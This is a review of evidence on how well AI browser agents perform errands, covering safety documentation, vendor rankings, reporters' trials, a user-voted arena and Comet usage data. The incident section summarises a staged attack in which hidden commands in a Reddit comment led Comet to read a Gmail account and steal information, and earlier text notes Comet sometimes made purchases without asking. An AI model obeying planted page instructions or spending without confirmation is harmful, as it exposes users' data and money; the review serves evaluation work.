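### Missing documents and missing safeguards

The researchers wrote "None found" when they found nothing public and "None" when they could confirm that something didn't exist. A company with a "None found" entry for testing may still have tested its product carefully without publishing anything about it. The researchers left out information about the underlying model and read documents only in English and Mandarin. They gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and only four gave substantive comments.

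Documentation alone can't establish what a product does, as Comet shows. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing for it, although Perplexity had published research on preventing prompt injection. They describe Comet as working without approval steps once a task begins. Yet it stopped to ask De Leon for his contact details when booking a restaurant, and in the fake Walmart test that Iqbal cites, it bought the watch without asking in some runs but not in others. A documented safeguard may also not work as a user expects, as Willison found with the watch mode in Atlas.

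As of June 2026, the Index's website still showed the 2025 edition. Some companies have published more since the cutoff date, so a new count would probably find fewer gaps. Anthropic, for example, has released attack success rates for Claude in Chrome with newer models. But OpenAI's system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 describe models rather than products, so under the Index's rules they might not count as documentation for OpenAI's Chrome extension or cloud browser.

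### Decodo's comparison of 45 agents

Decodo, a company that sells tools for collecting data from websites, published a ranking of 45 agents in August 2026. It gives each agent up to two points for each of ten functions, including filling in forms, making purchases, working across tabs and asking for confirmation. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* that Claude for Chrome and Amazon's Nova Act tied for first with 18 of 20 points, followed by Fellou and ChatGPT Desktop with 17. TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* lists the ChatGPT Chrome extension at 14.

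The ranking depends heavily on company documents. Decodo first scored how clearly each company described each function in its product pages, price lists and update notes. It then tried selected claims in real workflows and recorded crashes, timeouts and unfinished tasks. In an opinion piece on The Next Web, Decodo says it tested only "a handful" of the boldest claims, and most didn't hold up. The agent with the best documentation score got stuck on complex layouts and couldn't pass a simple CAPTCHA. Another agent completed two of ten tasks. A score of 18 out of 20 therefore doesn't mean an agent completes 90% of what users ask.

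Purchases and other transactions had the lowest average, at 0.43 out of 2. Six agents got full marks (Nova Act, BrowserOS, ChatGPT Desktop, Minded, Sigma Browser and Skyvern), so the other 39 averaged about 0.2. TechRadar took the low average to mean that agents often reach the checkout but can't complete a purchase. The average alone is weak evidence for that, because an agent could also score low if its maker doesn't advertise that it can make purchases.

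The figures on confirmation steps are just as hard to interpret. Lagonsin reports that ten agents had a documented confirmation step before irreversible actions. But of the 35 agents with documented multi-step tasks, 51% had none, which leaves about 17 that did. The two figures are consistent only if Decodo used a looser standard for the second, such as counting partial descriptions. Lagonsin also counts two agents with documentation of both a checkout and a pause before payment, while Decodo counts three in its opinion piece.

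High marks for a function can also mislead someone looking for an agent that completes errands. Brave Leo got full marks for working across tabs, but it couldn't type into a web page when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it earlier in 2026.

Decodo argues that many agents fail because they can't get proper access to a page, which is the kind of problem its products address. The ClawBench results partly support this claim, since bot defenses were the most common cause of failure in the sample of failed runs. Decodo published the piece through a program that charges contributors a fee, so it is closer to marketing than independent reporting.

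### Auto browse on seven errands

Reporters' trials at least show what happens when someone uses the finished product. In February 2026, Whitwam, writing for the technology site Ars Technica, gave Chrome's auto browse seven tasks and rated its performance on a 10-point scale for six of them.

| Task | Score | What happened |
|---|---:|---|
| Find an electricity plan in Texas | 10 | Found a suitable plan in a couple of minutes, without help |
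| Play the number puzzle 2048 | 8 | Made 149 moves in about 20 minutes, but stopped while there was still space on the board |
| Build a *Star Trek* fan website | 7 | Got stuck in a loop, then succeeded on a second run with the wrong pictures |
| Add discounted PlayStation 5 games to a wishlist | 7 | Included PlayStation 4 games and stopped before the end of the list |
| Turn a radio station's songs into a playlist | 6 | Failed on YouTube Music, then succeeded on Spotify |
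| Collect publicists' contact details from Gmail | 1 | Entered two contacts out of dozens, partly in the wrong columns |

The seventh task was to edit a public fan wiki by adding a section that argued a *Star Trek* character was murdered. The agent refused on the grounds that the edit would be vandalism. Whitwam didn't score this task and thought the refusal was probably for the best.

The average score was 6.5 out of 10, but this includes credit for partial success and for tasks that the agent finished only after more help. If first attempts had been graded pass or fail, auto browse would probably have passed only the electricity task, one of six, for a score of 17%.

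The agent had particular trouble with Google's products. It couldn't find the right buttons in YouTube Music, and it overwrote cells in Google Sheets. It searched Gmail through a separate tool instead of the web page, so Whitwam couldn't tell whether it had failed to find the messages or failed to copy them. It also wouldn't watch a page for more than a minute or two, although one task required it to listen to a radio station for an hour.

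A single attempt at the website task would have been misleading. On the first run, the agent couldn't open a menu that appears when the mouse hovers over a file. Whitwam then ran the same prompt again, as many users presumably would, and the agent switched to a list view without that menu and finished the site.

Ars Technica's *We let OpenAI’s “Agent Mode” surf the web for us*, from October 2025, tests Atlas on some of the same tasks. Its reviewer gave Atlas 9 out of 10 for the playlist, three points more than auto browse got. With so few attempts and informal scoring, the gap is weak evidence that Atlas was the better product.

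### Consumer Reports and its three tasks

In the trial for Consumer Reports, De Leon compared Atlas, Comet and Edge's Copilot Mode but did not score them. Besides the restaurant booking, he had them compare two laptops and summarize five emails. All three summarized the emails accurately. Comet took about 40 seconds, Edge one minute and Atlas two and a half minutes.

The laptop comparison showed larger differences. Atlas produced an accurate table in 2 minutes and 5 seconds, faster than De Leon could have made one himself. Comet took about as long on its first attempt, but reported that it couldn't open the manufacturers' pages and had used other sources. On its second attempt, it took about 90 seconds and listed the official pages, but then suggested trying to open them again for more accurate details. De Leon had to check the results himself, which removed much of the benefit.

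He concluded that the products weren't yet worth switching to. But two of his three tasks only involved gathering information, so the trial provides little evidence about purchases or applications. His verdict also applies to products from late 2025.

The Decoder reported that The Verge tested several AI browsers in December 2025 and found that none performed complex tasks reliably. Hands-on trials like this are useful for finding problems that a benchmark might miss, such as an agent that can't use a popular music service. But they are too small to show how common those problems are or how much the products have improved since.

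### Computer Agent Arena

A larger group of users can judge more tasks than one reporter. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Agent Arena*, describe a website where people compare two agents side by side. It works as follows:

1. The user chooses Windows or Ubuntu, another operating system, and sets up the starting screen, for example by opening a website or uploading a file.
2. The user writes a task, and two unnamed agents attempt it at the same time on identical cloud computers.
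3. The user watches recordings of both runs, picks the better agent or declares a tie, and marks whether each one completed the task correctly.
4. The website reveals which agents they were.

The researchers collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201 after removing unsuitable tasks and very weak agents. The votes came from 1,058 people, most of whom were paid participants. To check the judgments, three people labeled each of 100 runs. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.78 on correctness and 0.72 on which agent was better, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

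The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a strength β. The chance that users prefer agent A to agent B is

P(A beats B) = exp(β<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(β<sub>A</sub>) + exp(β<sub>B</sub>))

The researchers then convert each strength to an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess:

Elo = 1000 + 400 log<sub>10</sub>(exp(β))

The table shows six of the 12 agents.

| Agent | Elo score | Tasks marked correct |
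|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9% |
| Operator | 1064 | 37.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1002 | 34.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 11.8% |

The rating model predicts that users would prefer Claude Sonnet 4, which leads Operator by 103 points, in about 64% of comparisons between the two.

Operator came out slightly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Online-Mind2Web, but in the arena Claude 3.7 leads by about 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6. The arena's tasks include desktop programs as well as websites, and many are open-ended, so an agent that does well on one set may do worse on the other. When Wang and colleagues split 1,000 tasks by whether they resembled those in OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, the ranking changed again.

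Correctness influenced votes most, but users also liked agents that planned sensibly, recovered from errors and asked useful questions. Pass-or-fail benchmarks don't score the quality of an agent's questions. However, these users were watching recordings from a borrowed computer, and might have been less forgiving of a failed run if the agent had been using their own email or credit card.

The agents in the arena are from 2025 or earlier, and most of the results don't come from finished consumer products. The users also wrote their tasks for an experiment, often for pay, so the tasks may differ from what people give an agent at home.

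### What people ask Comet to do

Companies have records of what customers ask their agents to do but rarely publish them. When Google launched auto browse, it told Bloomberg that testers had used it for tasks such as scheduling appointments and filling in tedious forms, but did not say how often. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on which environments agents work in.

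The main exception is *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, a study of Comet by Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025). Five of the six researchers work at Perplexity. The team randomly sampled 100,000 people who had used Comet's agent between July 9 and October 22, 2025, and had a language model classify all the agent requests these people made. They counted only requests in which the agent took control of the browser or acted in a connected application, such as a calendar. The table shows some of the results. A request can involve more than one task.

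| Task | Share of agent requests |
|---|---:|
| Help with course exercises | 9.4% |
| Summarize or analyze research | 6.7% |
| Create or edit a document or form | 6.6% |
| Search for or filter products | 6.4% |
| Manage account settings or a profile | 4.3% |
| Search for flights or other transport | 2.6% |
| Complete a job application | 2.3% |
| Add goods to a shopping cart | 1.8% |
| Book a flight or other transport | 0.3% |
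| Book lodging | 0.1% |
| Book a restaurant | 0.1% |

Purchases of services made up 0.2% of requests, and purchases of goods less than 0.5%. Together, purchases and these three kinds of booking made up at most slightly more than 1%. But people often asked the agent to make other kinds of changes, such as editing a document, changing a setting or sending a job application.

### How well the benchmarks match these requests

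Comet's users most often had the agent work in Google's document tools (12.0% of requests), email (11.2%) and LinkedIn (9.4%), which together account for about a third of all requests. People normally sign in to these services, but WebVoyager and CAP leave out websites that require a login. A high score on either test is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent handles some of the most common uses.

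Two of WebVoyager's 15 websites, Booking.com and Google Flights, are for travel, but travel requests made up only 6.7% of Comet's use. Simulated sites cover some of what the live tests miss. REAL, for example, has a copy of Gmail with the user already signed in. ClawBench includes job applications, which were more common among Comet requests than all three kinds of booking combined.

Testers have good reason to give purchases and bookings a larger share of a benchmark than they make up of people's current requests. A user may lose hundreds of dollars if the agent books the wrong flight, but can search again if it returns a poor list of flights.

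The proportions might also differ for another product. Users who got Comet on its first day were 4.3% of all Comet users but made 18.9% of agent requests. On average, each made about nine times as many requests as those who joined after the general release. Perplexity also gave university students early access just as the school year began, which may help explain why course exercises came first. The study excludes business customers, private browsing sessions and people who had opted out of having their data used for training.

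The classification also contains errors. At the level of individual tasks, it matched the labels on 81% of 1,000 requests. Estimates for rare tasks such as hotel bookings could be off by a large factor if the model mislabeled even a small share of the much more common searches.

### Why a request says little about the result

Yang and colleagues counted users' requests but did not measure whether the agent fulfilled them. A retry after a failure counts as a second request, and a user who gives up after one failure looks the same as a user who is satisfied after one success. They left performance and common failures for later work.

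Flight bookings appeared in 9.5% of requests about flights and other transport. This low share can't show whether people distrust agents with their money, because even without an agent, people search for flights more often than they buy them. Some users may also have had the agent find a flight and then booked it themselves, or stopped asking for bookings after the agent failed to make one.

Travel made up a larger share of people's first agent requests than of their later ones, while the shares for work, study and job hunting grew. This could be because people were disappointed with travel searches or because they plan trips only occasionally.

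An agent can cause harm even when it does what the user asked. If it answers a quiz that a student was supposed to take alone, the student may learn less. Usage data can't separate this from legitimate help with an exercise, because both fall into the same category.

Perplexity has since published a measure that comes closer to capturing success. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared Computer, the company's agent for longer tasks, with its search product by matching sessions that began with nearly identical requests. Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for search, and its rate of dissatisfaction per request was 55% lower.

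That result suggests people found the agent's work more useful, but satisfied users may have missed mistakes, as participants in the studies of user supervision often did. The comparison also covers work in general, so it doesn't show how often an agent completes an errand on a website.

### Incident records

Public incident records are the most direct evidence of what has gone wrong, but it is hard to estimate users' risk from them. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of their 30 agents, including ChatGPT, Comet and Opera Neon. They found documented prompt injection weaknesses in two of the five browser agents. These counts include problems that security researchers discovered, so they don't mean that customers of eight agents suffered losses.

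Consumer Reports described a test in which researchers at Brave had Comet summarize a Reddit page with hidden commands in a comment. The agent accessed a Gmail account and stole information from it. Because the researchers staged the attack, it proved that the theft was possible but didn't show that it had happened to a customer. Perplexity told De Leon that users could stay safe by avoiding sites they don't trust, but attackers can also leave comments on trusted sites.

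A short list of incidents doesn't prove that agents are safe either. Suppose people make 100 million agent requests and one in 100,000 causes a serious mistake. That would be 1,000 mistakes, but each would become public only if the user noticed it, realized that the agent was responsible and reported it. To calculate a rate, researchers also need the number of requests. Yang and colleagues show how Comet's agent use grew but withhold the exact totals, so nobody outside Perplexity could use their study to calculate a rate, even with a complete list of incidents.
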